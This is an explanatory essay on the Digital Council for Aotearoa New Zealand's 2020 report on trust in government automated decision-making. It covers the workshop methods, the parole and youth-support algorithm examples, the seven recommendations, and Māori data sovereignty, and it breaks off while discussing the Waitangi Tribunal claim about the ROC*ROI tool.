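# The Digital Council's 2020 recommendations on trustworthy automated decision-making in New Zealand

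## The Digital Council and what people told its workshops

*Towards trustworthy and trusted automated decision-making in Aotearoa* (2020) is a report by the Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand, a small group that advises ministers, on what would make people comfortable when algorithms help decide things about them. (Aotearoa is the Māori name for New Zealand.) The Council addressed it to David Clark, then minister for the digital economy and for statistics. Toi Āria, the Massey University design unit that ran the workshops behind the report, published it on 16 April 2021. The Council recommended that the government fund community groups to lead their own data and automated decision-making projects, fund one public sector team to test and apply best practice, and set up a central public sector hub. It also recommended that the government work with companies and others on private sector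 rules or best practice, build systems from the perspectives of te ao Māori (the Māori world and worldview), build a diverse digital workforce, and raise the digital skills of public sector leaders.

Much of the evidence for these proposals came from workshops held over a few weeks in September and October 2020. The weight the recommendations deserve therefore depends partly on how the workshops ran and who came to them.

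### The Council and its subject

Two ministers, Kris Faafoi (government digital services) and James Shaw (statistics), set up the Council in February 2020. The government's plan for a chief technology officer had collapsed eighteen months earlier, and *New Digital Council takes on abandoned CTO role* (Wright, 2020) presented the Council as the replacement. The ministers' announcement, carried by Scoop as *Digital Experts To Provide Advice On Technological Change*, named seven members: Mitchell Pham as chair, Roger Dennis, Marianne Elliott, Kendall Flutey, Colin Gavaghan, Rachel Kelly and Nikora Ngaropo. Elliott and Gavaghan led the research. Gavaghan was also first author of a 2019 study of how the government used artificial intelligence.

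In an *Aide memoire to the Minister of Statistics* (2020), officials summed up the Council's job as advising on how to get the most social benefit from digital and data-driven technologies, with the aims of equality, inclusion, wellbeing and community resilience. The Council chose its own topic within that remit, and by June it had settled on trust in automated decision-making (ADM).

The Digital Council defined automated decision-making (ADM) as any decision process in which computer algorithms carry out some part, including those where a person makes the final decision. The definition covers both a streaming service that picks films without human review and a parole board that considers a risk score before making its own decision. New Zealand agencies mostly worked like the parole board. The Council cited a 2018 government stocktake, which found that humans reviewed and made almost all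 significant government decisions. People also choose the data and the criteria, and decide what happens to someone after the algorithm produces a score.

Agencies had already made commitments in this area under the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), which Shaw launched in July 2020. Twenty-one agencies had signed it when GovTech Review published *New Zealand agencies commit to algorithm charter*. Signatories agree to do six things: explain how algorithms inform their decisions, embed a te ao Māori perspective, consult the people affected by the algorithms, understand the limits of their data and manage bias in it, have peers review the algorithms for unintended consequences, and keep human oversight. Human oversight includes a contact point for questions and a channel for appeals.

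A risk matrix determines how strongly the Charter's commitments bind an agency. The agency estimates how likely an algorithm is to do unintended harm and how serious or widespread the harm would be, then combines the two into a rating. At low risk the agency "could" apply the Charter, at moderate risk it "should", and at high risk it "must". The drafters did not define "algorithm" in technical terms because, in their view, a very simple one can do as much damage as a complex one.

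The Digital Council praised the effort behind the Charter and thought it covered many of the right areas. But it noted that the Charter was voluntary and had no reporting or monitoring system, and that the matrix left agencies plenty of room to judge what counts as "high risk". An agency could therefore sign, rate its own system as moderate risk, do little, and face no routine check that would reveal this.

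### Why "trust", and why "trustworthy"

New Zealand officials had discussed public data use for some years in terms of "social licence", the idea that a community informally permits an organisation to do something the community might otherwise object to. The Digital Council chose "trust" and "trustworthiness" instead. It cited a literature review by the Brainbox Institute for this choice but did not give the reasons.

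West, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Māori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision-Making*, the second review that the Council commissioned, offer a plausible reason. The term rose to prominence in industries such as mining, where companies wanted to act without facing sanctions from the people nearby. A community that grants such permission must already trust the company a good deal, so the concept helps least where trust is missing. West and colleagues make this argument about Māori, though it seems to carry over to anyone who starts out distrustful. ("Trust" had troubles of its own: Māori experts told the Council that their language has no full equivalent.)

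Under the Council's working definition, quoted by West and colleagues, people trust when they are comfortable in a situation that leaves them vulnerable to someone else's actions. The published version defines trust as feeling "comfortable and confident" when other people's decisions or actions affect you, which the Council preferred for a broad audience. This wording loses the idea of vulnerability, although how exposed people felt mattered in at least one workshop.

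The Digital Council wanted systems that deserve trust because they are accurate, safe, just and suited to the task. Trust alone was not enough, since an agency can win it with good branding even when its system is bad. The Council also wanted to avoid public backlash, which can force a government to abandon a system and turn people against the technology generally. Its examples were Britain's 2020 exam-grading algorithm and Australia's "robodebt" welfare scheme.

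### How the workshops ran

The Brainbox review came early enough to inform the workshop scenarios. The Te Kotahi Research Institute wrote the review of Māori perspectives and ran a meeting of Māori experts. The research team also interviewed specialists in New Zealand, Britain, Canada and Singapore. Toi Āria then held workshops in Christchurch, Wellington and Palmerston North, and over Zoom for people elsewhere. Facilitators said "algorithms" because few people knew the term ADM.

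The main tool was the Comfort Board, a large grid on the floor with trust on one side and benefit on the other, each scored from 1 to 7. A diagonal runs from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable". According to Toi Āria's *The Comfort Board*, a facilitator reads out a scenario and people walk to the spot that matches their view. The two scales let people rate trust and benefit separately, where a single question would blur them. For example, someone who expects a visa algorithm to clear the queue but doubts the agency behind it could stand at benefit 6 and trust 2.

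The Digital Council wrote six two-part scenarios for the workshops, all fictional but modelled on real systems. After taking their places, participants said what would make them more comfortable. At the end, they grouped these ideas into themes and picked out the most important.

| Scenario | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Media | A streaming service recommends films and music from your data | The service asks for more information to refine its choices |
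| Recruitment | A search engine sorts job results and collects personal data | An algorithm filters your CV |
| Youth support | An agency offers your teenage school leaver help because of a risk score | You consider the score's accuracy and how well the help works |
| Immigration | A risk tool helps officials decide visa applications faster | You consider how the assessment works on appeal |
| Health | An algorithm sets priorities on a surgical waiting list | The health board adjusts priorities using Māori and Pacific health indicators |
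| Criminal justice | A score of reconviction and imprisonment risk informs parole | You consider whether the score is statistically and socially fair |

Two features of the method affect how to read the results. Pham explained in one of the chair's weekly notes that the scenarios contained deliberate "information gaps" meant to provoke discomfort and get people talking. Facilitators also told participants they could answer for themselves, their family, their community or the country. Toi Āria had added that instruction after a Māori participant in an early trial objected that he could not see himself or his community in the exercise. The instruction probably improved the conversations, but it also meant that two people on the same square may have been answering different questions.

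### The parole scenario

The criminal justice scenario drew on ROC*ROI, which stands for risk of reconviction times risk of imprisonment. The Department of Corrections uses the tool's scores to inform several decisions, including parole. According to West and colleagues, the tool holds the criminal histories of more than 130,000 offenders and applies weights from all of them to each new case.

The Digital Council quoted at length a member of the public who argued against using an algorithm in parole decisions. This participant was happy for algorithms to check whether a stamp is the right way up. But a parole tool has to learn from past decisions, and it learns to predict reconviction, which requires a person to reoffend, get caught and get convicted. The participant argued that catching and convicting people in New Zealand already involves a great deal of bias, so the score would "just self-perpetuate".

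As a hypothetical example, suppose that in each of two groups, 40 of every 100 people released from prison reoffend. Police watch the first group more closely, so courts convict 30 of its 40 reoffenders but only 15 of the second group's 40. A tool that predicts convictions perfectly will rate the first group at twice the risk of the second, although both reoffend at the same rate. Checking the scores against later reconvictions will not reveal the error, because the later data have the same skew. If high scores keep the first group in prison longer or lead to closer supervision after release, the gap in recorded convictions may grow.

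In its rationale for the tool, which West and colleagues quote, Corrections argued that statistics predict risk more accurately than professionals do, and that professionals may overrate the risk of some ethnic groups because of stereotypes. A score could carry bias and still be fairer than a prejudiced officer. Some workshop participants saw this, and said that people should not compare algorithms with perfect human decision-makers, who do not exist. A workshop could not settle whether ROC*ROI is fairer than human judges, because that would take a study comparing the two, using a measure of reoffending that depends less on policing.

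Participants also raised objections that unbiased data would not resolve. *Towards trusted and trustworthy automated decision making in Aotearoa* (Brown and Pendergrast, 2024) quotes one participant on the same scenario: "It's just comparing them to other people who have done the same thing." A young person who had been in state care wanted the system to consider whether a prisoner was changing in jail, which a criminal history can hardly show.

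### Who took part

The Digital Council's report gives the number of participants as 186 in its text and 187 in its tables. Kelly and Anna Pendergrast, two of the report's drafters, also gave 187 in New Public's *Can New Zealanders trust an automated government?*.

The choice of people matters more. Toi Āria recruited through community organisations and advocacy groups, because the Council wanted to hear from those most likely to suffer harm from ADM, as Pham wrote in *Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand #weeknotes (19)*. The groups were:

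- blind and vision impaired people
- ethnic community leaders, and young people from ethnic communities
- Māori and Pacific youth, and Pacific youth leaders
- women with migrant and refugee backgrounds
- Whānau Ora navigators, who are Māori health advocates (whānau means family, including extended family)
- young people with experience of state care
- members of the general public.

Participants were fairly young and urban. In the Digital Council's tables, the largest age group is 18 to 24, with 53 people. Women outnumber men by 99 to 69, and only 18 people lived in rural areas. Thirty-eight identified as Māori. Ten described their confidence with digital technology as limited, against 103 who called it very good or excellent, so few participants were people who struggle most with online services. Asked about disability, 22 said yes, 67 said no and 98 gave no answer, so the true share of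 disabled participants is unknown.

The Digital Council acknowledged that its workshop participants were not statistically representative, and attributed this to Covid-19 restrictions and limited resources. It held no workshop specifically for people in Auckland, the country's largest city, or for rural people, or for disabled people other than those with impaired vision. It did consult a coalition of disabled people's organisations separately.

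It also printed no scores from the Comfort Board, only themes and quotations, so readers cannot tell how many people held each view, or how much less comfortable they were with the parole algorithm than with film recommendations. "Many participants" may mean sixty or a hundred and sixty. The closest thing to a comparison is Pham's report that one workshop with disabled people trusted the surgery algorithm less than the immigration one. A participant suggested that this was because the immigration tool would never affect them directly. This is a single group with no figures, but it fits the older definition of trust, which includes vulnerability.

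### What participants said

People were fairly comfortable with algorithms that do simple or low-risk work quickly, or that assist a human. They were much less comfortable when an algorithm informed a complex decision with a large effect on someone's life. The Digital Council treated complexity and high stakes together here, but the quotations suggest that the two don't always coincide. A job application matters a lot, yet one person quoted by Brown and Pendergrast would trust an algorithm to match "hard skills" such as software knowledge, and would distrust it only for judging softer ones. A Pacific youth leader preferred an algorithm with real-time data to a doctor, because doctors get tired and emotional. For these two people at least, how much interpretation a decision needs seems to have mattered more than how high its stakes are.

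Participants rarely discussed the algorithm by itself. Even when it worked as designed, they were uncomfortable with it if the help that followed was poor. Their comfort also depended heavily on who ran the system. The Digital Council found very low trust in government agencies that use automated decision-making for high-stakes decisions, especially in the workshops with Māori, Pacific and vision impaired people. One vision impaired participant suspected that health professionals had built their own idea of "quality of life" into the waiting-list criteria, with no disabled person there to correct it. The Council had sought out people with reason to be wary, so these findings don't measure how New Zealanders in general feel.

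Low trust may also make the data less accurate. A participant in the youth support scenario, again in Brown and Pendergrast, warned that government records on Māori and Pacific communities will contain lies, because people who distrust the state's agents do not tell them the truth. If that is right, an agency has to earn trust before it can fix its data.

Participants complained most strongly about "deficit" data, meaning records that agencies collect when people are in trouble. A Whānau Ora navigator described asking a welfare office how some families were doing after they had come off the benefit. The office had no information about them because its job was to pay benefits. Such records stop at about the point where a family's situation improves, so an algorithm trained on them learns mostly from the bad years. Young people had a related worry, asking whether a risk score from childhood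 would follow them for life. One navigator told the Digital Council's researchers, "Focus on what matters to us, not what's the matter with us." The navigators wanted agencies to collect data on strengths and hopes too.

### What would have made them more comfortable

Participants wanted people like themselves to help design these systems, but they disagreed about how large a part they should have. Some asked for consultation on the criteria, others for joint development, and some wanted the government to hand over leadership altogether. Their disagreement showed in responses to the health scenario, in which the health board sets up Māori and Pacific advisory groups. A member of the general public found this reassuring, but a Whānau Ora navigator called it a token gesture because the board itself would set up the groups.

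They also wanted to know what was going on. The Digital Council sorted these requests into four kinds of transparency:

- **The system:** what it is for, who built it and set the criteria, who governs and maintains it.
- **The data:** what information goes in, how the agency collected it and how long it keeps it.
- **The criteria:** the rules and weights, and the reasons for a particular decision.
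- **The algorithm:** the code and how it works, in terms that a non-expert can follow.

The distinction is useful because an agency can provide one kind without the others. A patient would learn almost nothing from source code about why somebody else got surgery first, but might learn something from a list of the variables and their weights. Participants also saw a drawback, which is that people who know the exact criteria may be able to game them. Participants probably wanted more information partly because Toi Āria had left gaps in the scenarios. That can't be the only reason, because some of them had not known that government agencies used such algorithms at all.

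For participants, openness was not enough without a way to respond to decisions. They told the Digital Council that they wanted notice when an algorithm was helping to decide about them, a plain explanation of the result, and a person to talk to, face to face if possible. They wanted to be able to contest the outcome, though one participant mentioned the stress of appealing and wondered whether anyone corrects the algorithm afterwards. They also wanted clear rules or legislation, and someone able to check that agencies comply and to enforce the rules when they don't. Agencies that had signed the Charter had already committed to giving the public explanations, a contact point and a channel for appeals, but nobody was responsible for checking that they did. The Council returned to that problem, somewhat cautiously, when it proposed a central hub.

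## Community projects, a central hub, skills and funding

New Zealand agencies already had guidance on algorithms in 2020. In an appendix, the Digital Council listed twelve frameworks and five Acts, including the Algorithm Charter, the Privacy Act and a questionnaire that the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) had created to check its new projects for privacy, human rights and ethical problems. The Council complained that agencies applied these inconsistently and that nobody coordinated them, so people building a system might not know everything they were supposed to do. It also blamed entrenched power structures and a conservative attitude to risk.

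If that diagnosis is right, another set of principles for government would not help much. Apart from Recommendation 5, on te ao Māori perspectives, the Council mostly proposed trials, coordination and training. It left open the possibility of new rules for parts of the private sector.

### Projects led by communities

Under Recommendation 1, the government would pay for three to five projects in which communities lead their own work on data or automated decision-making. Workshop participants had wanted services that reflected their own circumstances. The Digital Council thought the main obstacle was that nobody in government was deliberately sharing power with communities or funding them to use it. One of the Māori experts it consulted said that people don't lose power when they share it.

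A community might collect data about its own aspirations, monitor a local ecosystem, or use an algorithm to help with planning. The Council set these conditions:

- The community decides on clear objectives.
- The group in charge has established structures and existing relationships with the relevant agencies.
- Funding lasts two to three years, with maintenance costs on top.
- The government helps to keep and expand whatever works.
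- Evaluation is light, and measures outcomes that the community has chosen.
- At least one project is Māori-led.
- The groups share what they learn, so that other communities and agencies can copy it.

The condition on evaluation probably matters most. The welfare office that the Whānau Ora navigator visited would probably judge a project by how many people stopped receiving payments. A community group could also count what happened next, such as a parent finishing a course or keeping a job. But five projects with five definitions of success would be hard to compare, and the government would still have to choose which ones to expand.

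It is less clear whether these projects would reach the people or the decisions that worried participants most. Groups that already have a relationship with an agency are easier to fund, but the most distrustful communities may not have one. The Council's examples are also very different from parole or visa decisions. They would show whether the government can hand over money and control, but not whether it can do so when someone's liberty is at stake.

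### One government team that applies everything

Recommendation 2 is for cases where the government should stay in charge, which the Digital Council thought would be common. An agency keeps responsibility for the system but designs it with the people affected, whereas in a community project the community picks the problem and decides what to do about it.

The Council wanted the government to fund one team, from a single agency or several, to apply the frameworks fully and show others how, because it didn't think the whole public sector could apply every framework at once. The team would work on a new system, or one already due for an update, where the stakes are high and the people affected have little trust. It would list every relevant framework at the start and work through them methodically, with outside experts where necessary. It would also assess the algorithm for equity, involve affected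 communities throughout, and publish guidance and reusable components.

The Council wanted the team to share its work regularly rather than publish only at the end. It knew that agencies fear sharing work when things go wrong, so it asked for leaders who would protect the team while it took risks. Pham had given the minister similar advice in late 2020, recommending experiments that allow for failure "at a small, controlled level".

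This advice is hard to apply to a high-stakes system. When the report came out, Pham said that algorithms are never right the first time and improve only through real-world use, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Govt urged to keep algorithms in check*. That may be true, but the early mistakes can harm people. A team could reduce the risk by first running a new tool alongside the existing process, without using its scores in decisions. The Council left such details to the team.

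A well-funded team with supportive bosses, working on something its agency already wanted to do, could show that it is possible to apply all the frameworks together. But one such success would be weaker evidence of what an ordinary agency would do without the extra money.

### An illustration: the youth-support algorithm

The Council did not choose a system for this team. The algorithm behind the youth-support scenario is only an illustration here, but a useful one because MSD has published a fair amount about it.

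The service offers help to young people who are not in employment, education or training (NEET). According to MSD's *How our Youth Service for NEET works*, a statistical model estimates how much time school leavers will spend on a benefit at ages 18 and 19. It uses their school history, their contact with the child protection agency Oranga Tamariki, and whether their parents received income support. MSD refers the 10% with the highest estimates to community providers, subject to eligibility rules. A provider then phones, explains the referral and asks whether the young person wants to take part. Anyone can decline or leave later.

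The ministry reported a "lift" of 3.22 for the top 10%, meaning that the model found the right people 3.22 times as often as random selection would. A random tenth of school leavers would include about 10% of those the model is meant to find, so on the usual definition of lift, the model's top tenth includes about 32% of them. The automatic referrals miss the remaining two-thirds or so. Many of those may still get help, because young people can also approach a provider themselves and providers recruit through schools.

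In *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues (2019) warned against scrutinising an algorithm less closely just because it offers a benefit. If it is inaccurate enough, many people who need the benefit won't get it. A team following Recommendation 2 would have to look at the young people the model leaves out as well as those it flags.

Such a team would also have to discuss the data with young people and their families. One Whānau Ora navigator objected to judging people by things in their parents' past, and parental benefit history is one of the model's inputs. Removing it might make the model less accurate, so the team could publish the lift with and without it to show the difference. The team could also discuss consent, since MSD links the records and produces a rating before the phone call.

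Openness would also need to improve. MSD's companion web page, *How our Youth Service NEET works*, describes the model in plain language, but anyone who wants the technical report has to email the ministry's privacy officer. On the same page, the ministry claims that the service has improved participants' educational achievements.

The evidence on the Youth Service is mixed. Marc de Boer's *The effectiveness of the Youth Service NEET programme* (2025), written for MSD, compared participants with similar young people who had not taken part. Those who started between 2017 and 2020 had slightly higher qualifications after a year, but they spent 73.0 weeks of the next two years in employment, education or training, against 76.3 for the comparison group. MSD cut the number of young people per coach from 43 to 20 in 2020, but later participants did no better on this measure.

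De Boer cautioned that matching may have missed differences between the groups, and that the comparison group may have received other help. Covid-19 also disrupted the service. The figures therefore don't show that the programme did harm, but they give no evidence that it increased time in work or study. Improving the model alone would not address participants' worry that the help itself might be poor.

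### The hub

Recommendation 3 answers a simpler problem: nobody had a full picture of ADM in government, and people outside it had no single place to ask. The Digital Council proposed a hub, run by a small public sector team with proper funding, that would start as a neutral repository of information. In its first phase the team would:

- find out how agencies use ADM, share that knowledge widely and build relationships with project leaders
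- collect the relevant frameworks and find out where agencies need more guidance or face other barriers
- act as a central contact for questions, concerns and complaints from anyone, inside or outside government.

The government would then review the hub and decide what it should do next. The Council said later phases might include filling gaps in the frameworks, writing guidance, training agencies, ensuring that projects have appropriate governance and respect human rights, and "considering a monitoring and compliance function".

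The Council described the hub as bringing "cohesion and oversight", but the first phase focuses on cohesion, with very little oversight. For example, the hub could receive a complaint about a visa algorithm, but the Council gave it no power to demand documents from Immigration New Zealand or to make the agency change anything. It is also hard to see how the hub could later ensure good governance without some way to monitor it.

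In 2019 Gavaghan and colleagues had proposed a much stronger model, an independent regulator. An agency that wanted to use a new predictive algorithm, or to use an existing one for a new purpose, would first assess it internally and send the regulator a report. If the regulator was not satisfied that the agency could manage the risks, it could ask for more information, set conditions or, in rare cases, refuse permission. It would also keep a register of the algorithms in use, receive regular reports from agencies, and publish an annual report that included each algorithm's inputs and outputs, except where publishing them would help people game the system.

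In July 2020, while co-leading the Council's research, Gavaghan still thought an oversight and regulatory body covering all of government was a good idea, according to Global Government Forum's *New Zealand launches government algorithm standards*. The Council did not say why it recommended less than this. It had tested its ideas in two workshops with senior officials, which may have favoured proposals that agencies would accept, though this is a guess. There is also a reasonable case for starting with a helpful repository rather than a regulator, since agencies may be more willing to tell it about their problems, and a regulator needs to know which systems exist before it can inspect them.

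### Rules for private companies

Companies told the Digital Council that they wanted certainty about regulation, and workshop participants wanted companies to follow clear rules. In Recommendation 4, the Council therefore proposed that the government work with Māori, businesses and communities to write best-practice guidelines, drawing on existing ones. They would also identify where formal rules are necessary and begin developing them. To encourage companies to adopt the guidelines and rules, they would look for incentives and show companies how they would benefit.

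The Council argued against blanket regulation because uses of ADM vary too much. A rule strict enough for an algorithm that rejects job applicants could be pointless for one that suggests films. The Privacy Act already applies to every organisation that handles personal data, and the Council thought companies had plenty of principles to choose from. It thought some uses might need firmer regulation but did not name them.

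The Council's comparison with food safety slightly weakens its case for guidelines. Food businesses have clear rules largely because those rules are binding, and a government can adapt binding rules to different risks. So the variety of algorithms is a good argument against one uniform rule, but a weaker one for relying on guidelines.

The evidence behind this recommendation was also thinner, since only the media and recruitment scenarios concerned private uses. And New Zealand has limited power over foreign technology companies. Gavaghan and colleagues thought regulating the large multinationals was urgent, but expected it to take longer than regulating government because much of it would require international agreements.

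### Who builds the systems, and who is in charge

Participants said they would be more comfortable if people like them helped build these systems. In the youth-support scenario, a member of the public suspected that the algorithm's authors were "white middle-aged men". Recommendation 6 asks the government to hire and develop a public sector digital workforce that reflects the population, and to encourage private companies to do the same.

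The Digital Council suggested options such as diversity targets and hiring practices that value diversity. It also wanted a training pipeline from childhood to university and beyond, safe workplaces, and support for emerging leaders. Teams would include social scientists, designers and human rights specialists as well as programmers.

Diverse teams should help most with human choices, such as which problem to solve or what counts as quality of life on a surgical waiting list. They would help less with a parole score trained on skewed conviction records, because they would have to use the same records. One participant wanted diverse teams to remove "obvious bias", which seems a realistic aim.

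Training also takes time. The Māori experts the Council consulted supported building skills, but Pham recorded their concern that this focus can delay responsibility for present problems. They also asked for changes in hiring, including that no Māori person should have to work alone in a technology team.

Recommendation 7 focuses on senior leaders, whom an earlier government plan for digital inclusion had identified as being at risk of falling behind, particularly in adapting to rapid change. The Council proposed a condensed course in digital leadership for senior officials, with a version for "interested Ministers". All senior leaders would have training in Te Tiriti and human rights. People in data and digital roles could take courses or go on secondment to technology companies.

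Senior people make important decisions about algorithms. The New Zealand Government's form for joining the Algorithm Charter has spaces for the names of the chief executive, the chief privacy officer and the senior manager responsible for algorithms. Executives provide little protection if they cannot question a risk rating.

But the Council left out the visa officers, parole board members and others who use the scores, unless they are senior leaders or work in digital roles. Gavaghan and colleagues cited research showing that people tend to overrate a machine's output, and warned that a human in the loop may provide only "token reassurance". They suggested advising decision-makers to form their own view before looking at the score, although they wanted more research on whether this works. Such training would have fitted well into Recommendation 7.

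### Coordination and money

Several government agencies shared responsibility for digital matters, including Statistics New Zealand, the Department of Internal Affairs and the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment. The Digital Council therefore suggested a small public sector team to turn the recommendations into projects. The team would find an organisation to host each project, coordinate funding, remove obstacles and make sure communities took part. It would oversee delivery of all the recommendations, while the hub would deal with ADM across government. The Council offered to help the team, especially in reaching the people affected.

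The Council also asked for a long-term plan to track progress on all seven recommendations and wanted them built into a wider national digital strategy. It warned that agencies would need money for any extra work, and that attempting the recommendations "on a shoestring is a recipe for failure".

But the Council did not estimate the cost of any of the recommendations. The community projects alone could require between six project-years of funding (three projects for two years) and fifteen (five projects for three years), before maintenance, and the Council did not say what one year would cost. Nor did it say which recommendations should come first if money was short. Its warning against shoestring funding is therefore hard to apply, because a minister could fund a small version of everything and reasonably claim to have followed the advice.

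### How the package compares with what participants asked for

The recommendations answer some requests much better than others.

| What participants wanted | Closest proposal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| To lead or help design systems | Community projects; the government team | Covers a handful of projects |
| Data about strengths as well as problems | Community projects | No change to what agencies collect elsewhere |
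| People like them building systems | Diverse workforce | Targets are optional |
| To understand how algorithms work | Published work from the government team; information from the hub | The courses are for officials and ministers |
| Notice when an algorithm helps decide about them | None directly | No duty to notify people |
| Open information about systems, data and criteria | The hub's account of ADM in government | No requirement for a public register |
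| A way to contest decisions | The hub's contact point for complaints | No right of appeal |
| Rules that someone checks and enforces | Possible later work by the hub; private sector rules | No commitment to enforcement in government |
| A choice about how agencies use their data | None directly | No new consent requirement |

The proposals are strongest on participation and weakest on obliging agencies to act. The Digital Council's answer was that the recommendations were "a first step, not a full recipe" and should build on existing work. The Charter already covers explanations and appeals, so the Council arguably didn't need to reinvent them.

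People have fairly good protection when they want an explanation. Gavaghan and colleagues explained that the Official Information Act already gives people a right to reasons for official decisions, and that courts have said those reasons must be understandable. Protection is weaker for appeals, because the Charter is voluntary, and there is almost none for notice. The New Zealand Government did not commit in the Charter to telling each person that an algorithm has played a part in a decision about them. Gavaghan and colleagues had argued that a right to human involvement would also require a "right to know" about the automation, since most people would otherwise never think to use it. Without that knowledge, most people would also never think to ask for reasons or make a complaint.

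A register would have helped with this. In *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, johnielb traces the recommendation for one to Gavaghan's 2019 study and notes that the government has since promised a central AI register by 2027.

Individual rights would still have solved only part of the problem. Gavaghan and colleagues doubted that affected people would usually have the knowledge or means to hold an agency to account, or to see how an algorithm treats whole populations. A prisoner appealing against a parole score can dispute the facts of one case, but has little chance of discovering that the tool overestimates the risk posed by everyone from a heavily policed area. Someone with access to all the scores has to check for that. Under the Council's proposals, this would probably have become the hub's job if the government had built the hub and then decided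 to give it monitoring powers. The Council set no date for that decision.

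## Te Tiriti o Waitangi and Māori data sovereignty in the recommendations

In Recommendation 5, the Digital Council asked the government to build ADM systems from te ao Māori perspectives. It took the six actions almost word for word from a report that West and colleagues at Te Kotahi Research Institute finished in November 2020. The Council wanted all six in every public sector ADM project, because ADM was already affecting Māori communities. This was far more ambitious than Recommendation 2, which involved a single team. The Council didn't explain why the six actions would be easier to apply everywhere than the existing frameworks.

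West and colleagues reviewed the literature and then held a wānanga (a meeting for discussion and shared learning) at Waipapa Marae on 21 October 2020. They named 17 participants, most of them Māori with expertise in technology. The literature had a lot on who should control Māori data but little on algorithms, so West and colleagues had to extend an argument about data to the decisions agencies make with it.

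### Why Māori claim rights in data

Te Tiriti o Waitangi is the treaty that Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. The Digital Council called it the founding framework for sharing power between Māori and the Crown, which today means the New Zealand state. Courts have drawn several principles from it, and West and colleagues thought partnership, active protection and redress mattered most for automated decision-making. They also relied on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and its principle of free, prior and informed consent. An agency that follows this principle has to ask before it uses people's data and accept a refusal.

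Māori data sovereignty connects Te Tiriti o Waitangi to the handling of data. Data sovereignty usually concerns which country's laws apply to data, but Indigenous data sovereignty means that the people the data came from, including tribes and other kinship groups, keep the right to control it wherever it is stored. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, defined Māori data in its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter* (2020) as digital or digitisable information about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. This covers a Māori patient's hospital record, a recording of a Māori song and perhaps the readings from a river.

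Te Mana Raraunga wanted iwi (tribes) to have a part in decisions about who uses data, and access to the data they need for their own decisions. West and colleagues recalled, for example, that figures on the loss of the Māori language in the 1970s inspired a movement, led by Māori organisations, that created Māori-language preschools and schools.

### Harm that individual consent misses

New Zealand police have a national programme that tests wastewater for methamphetamine and other drugs. The samples can't identify anyone, so the programme complies with privacy law. But the results describe whole communities, and West and colleagues saw the programme as a possible extension of surveillance over them. Individual consent doesn't help much because the police have no particular person to ask, yet everyone in a town with high readings could face closer policing or a worse reputation.

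Consent can also fail when an agency finds a new use for data. West and colleagues described a 2019 pilot in which the housing agency Kāinga Ora planned to put sensors in state houses, with the tenants' agreement, to take measurements including temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide. Its policy allowed it to give the data to MSD or the police if they requested it under any law. Carbon dioxide levels can show how many people are in a room, so the data might be used to investigate benefit fraud, which tenants had not clearly agreed to when they accepted sensors in the hope of a drier house.

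In 2017 Te Mana Raraunga proposed "cultural licence" as an alternative to social licence. To gain it, an agency would need the collective trust of iwi and other Māori Treaty partners as well as the comfort of individuals. For the wastewater programme, this might mean agreeing with iwi where to test, who sees the results and what the police may do with them.

Like social licence, cultural licence depends on trust. It seems to get most of its force from the conditions that Te Mana Raraunga attached, which were access to data and a part in decisions. It is unclear who could grant cultural licence. The same sewers serve people from many iwi and people who belong to none, and the experts at the wānanga recognised that any central Māori body would need a mandate from iwi and hapū (clans or subtribes).

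### The trouble with "trust"

The Digital Council asked what would help people trust ADM, but the Māori experts doubted that this was the right question. Te reo Māori (the Māori language) has several words related to trust but no full equivalent, and each of those words could have started a different discussion. Participants thought that a wānanga on Māori perspectives should take place entirely in te reo.

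The experts objected more strongly to the definition of trust that the Brainbox researchers had given them, which was being vulnerable in the face of risk while still expecting a good outcome. They thought it unreasonable, on that definition, to expect Māori ever to trust the government's use of ADM. One comment was, "It's hard to trust ADM's when manual decision-making was never trustworthy".

West and colleagues warned the Crown against "deficit thinking", which here would mean treating low trust as a fault in Māori. They added that agencies had themselves shown little trust in Māori, often ignoring or playing down their warnings about proposed programmes. Using a service also does not prove that people trust it. Someone who is uneasy about Facebook may still share data with it because it is useful.

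The Council accepted that trust might not be the best framing, but kept it. It also wanted systems to deserve trust, so its disagreement with the experts is smaller than it looks. But an agency could make a system more accurate and explain it better without becoming more accountable to Māori, and the experts cared a great deal about accountability.

### Mana-mahi

West and colleagues organised the experts' views under the mana-mahi framework, which Te Mana Raraunga had used to divide up work on data sovereignty. Its three *mana* (power and authority) principles cover governance, and its three *mahi* (work) principles cover practice.

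| Part | Principle | What the experts wanted for ADM |
|---|---|---|
| Mana | Whanaungatanga (obligations) | Openness about systems, including the outside companies that build them |
| Mana | Rangatiratanga (authority) | Māori in decision-making positions; consent that people can withdraw |
| Mana | Kotahitanga (collective benefits) | Māori framing of the problems that systems should solve |
| Mahi | Whakapapa (relationships) | A traceable history of whose data went into a decision and who chose the variables |
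| Mahi | Manaakitanga (reciprocity) | Knowledge of what data agencies hold, and real collaboration in using it |
| Mahi | Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) | Someone responsible for looking after each algorithm |

Guardianship is perhaps the least familiar principle. One expert compared an algorithm to a carved post: "You don't leave a carving alone in the rain." Whoever receives the carving has a duty to care for it, and an agency that buys a fair algorithm and never tests it again would fail in that duty.

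Some of the experts also doubted that designers could simply remove bias, because everyone involved has biases and interests. They wanted designers to state the competing interests openly and negotiate the trade-offs.

### ROC*ROI and the Tribunal

West and colleagues tested these concerns on ROC*ROI, the reconviction score behind the workshops' parole scenario. The tool uses fixed facts, such as age at first conviction, to estimate how likely an offender is to be convicted and imprisoned again within five years. Corrections uses the score to decide whom to prioritise for rehabilitation, according to the Waitangi Tribunal's summary in Scoop's *Offender Assessment Policies Report* (2005). The score also informs pre-sentence reports and parole, so an offender with a high score may get priority for rehabilitation but also spend longer in prison.

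The original version gave extra weight to Māori ethnicity, so a Māori person scored higher than a non-Māori person with the same history. Tom Hemopo challenged this on behalf of the iwi Ngāti Kahungunu before the Tribunal, which investigates claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty. His claim, Wai 1024, also covered MaCRNs (Māori Culture-Related Needs), a separate assessment that Corrections used only for offenders who identified as Māori. He alleged that the two tools disadvantaged Māori in the type and length of their sentences, and that Corrections had consulted Māori poorly and failed to monitor the tools' effects properly.

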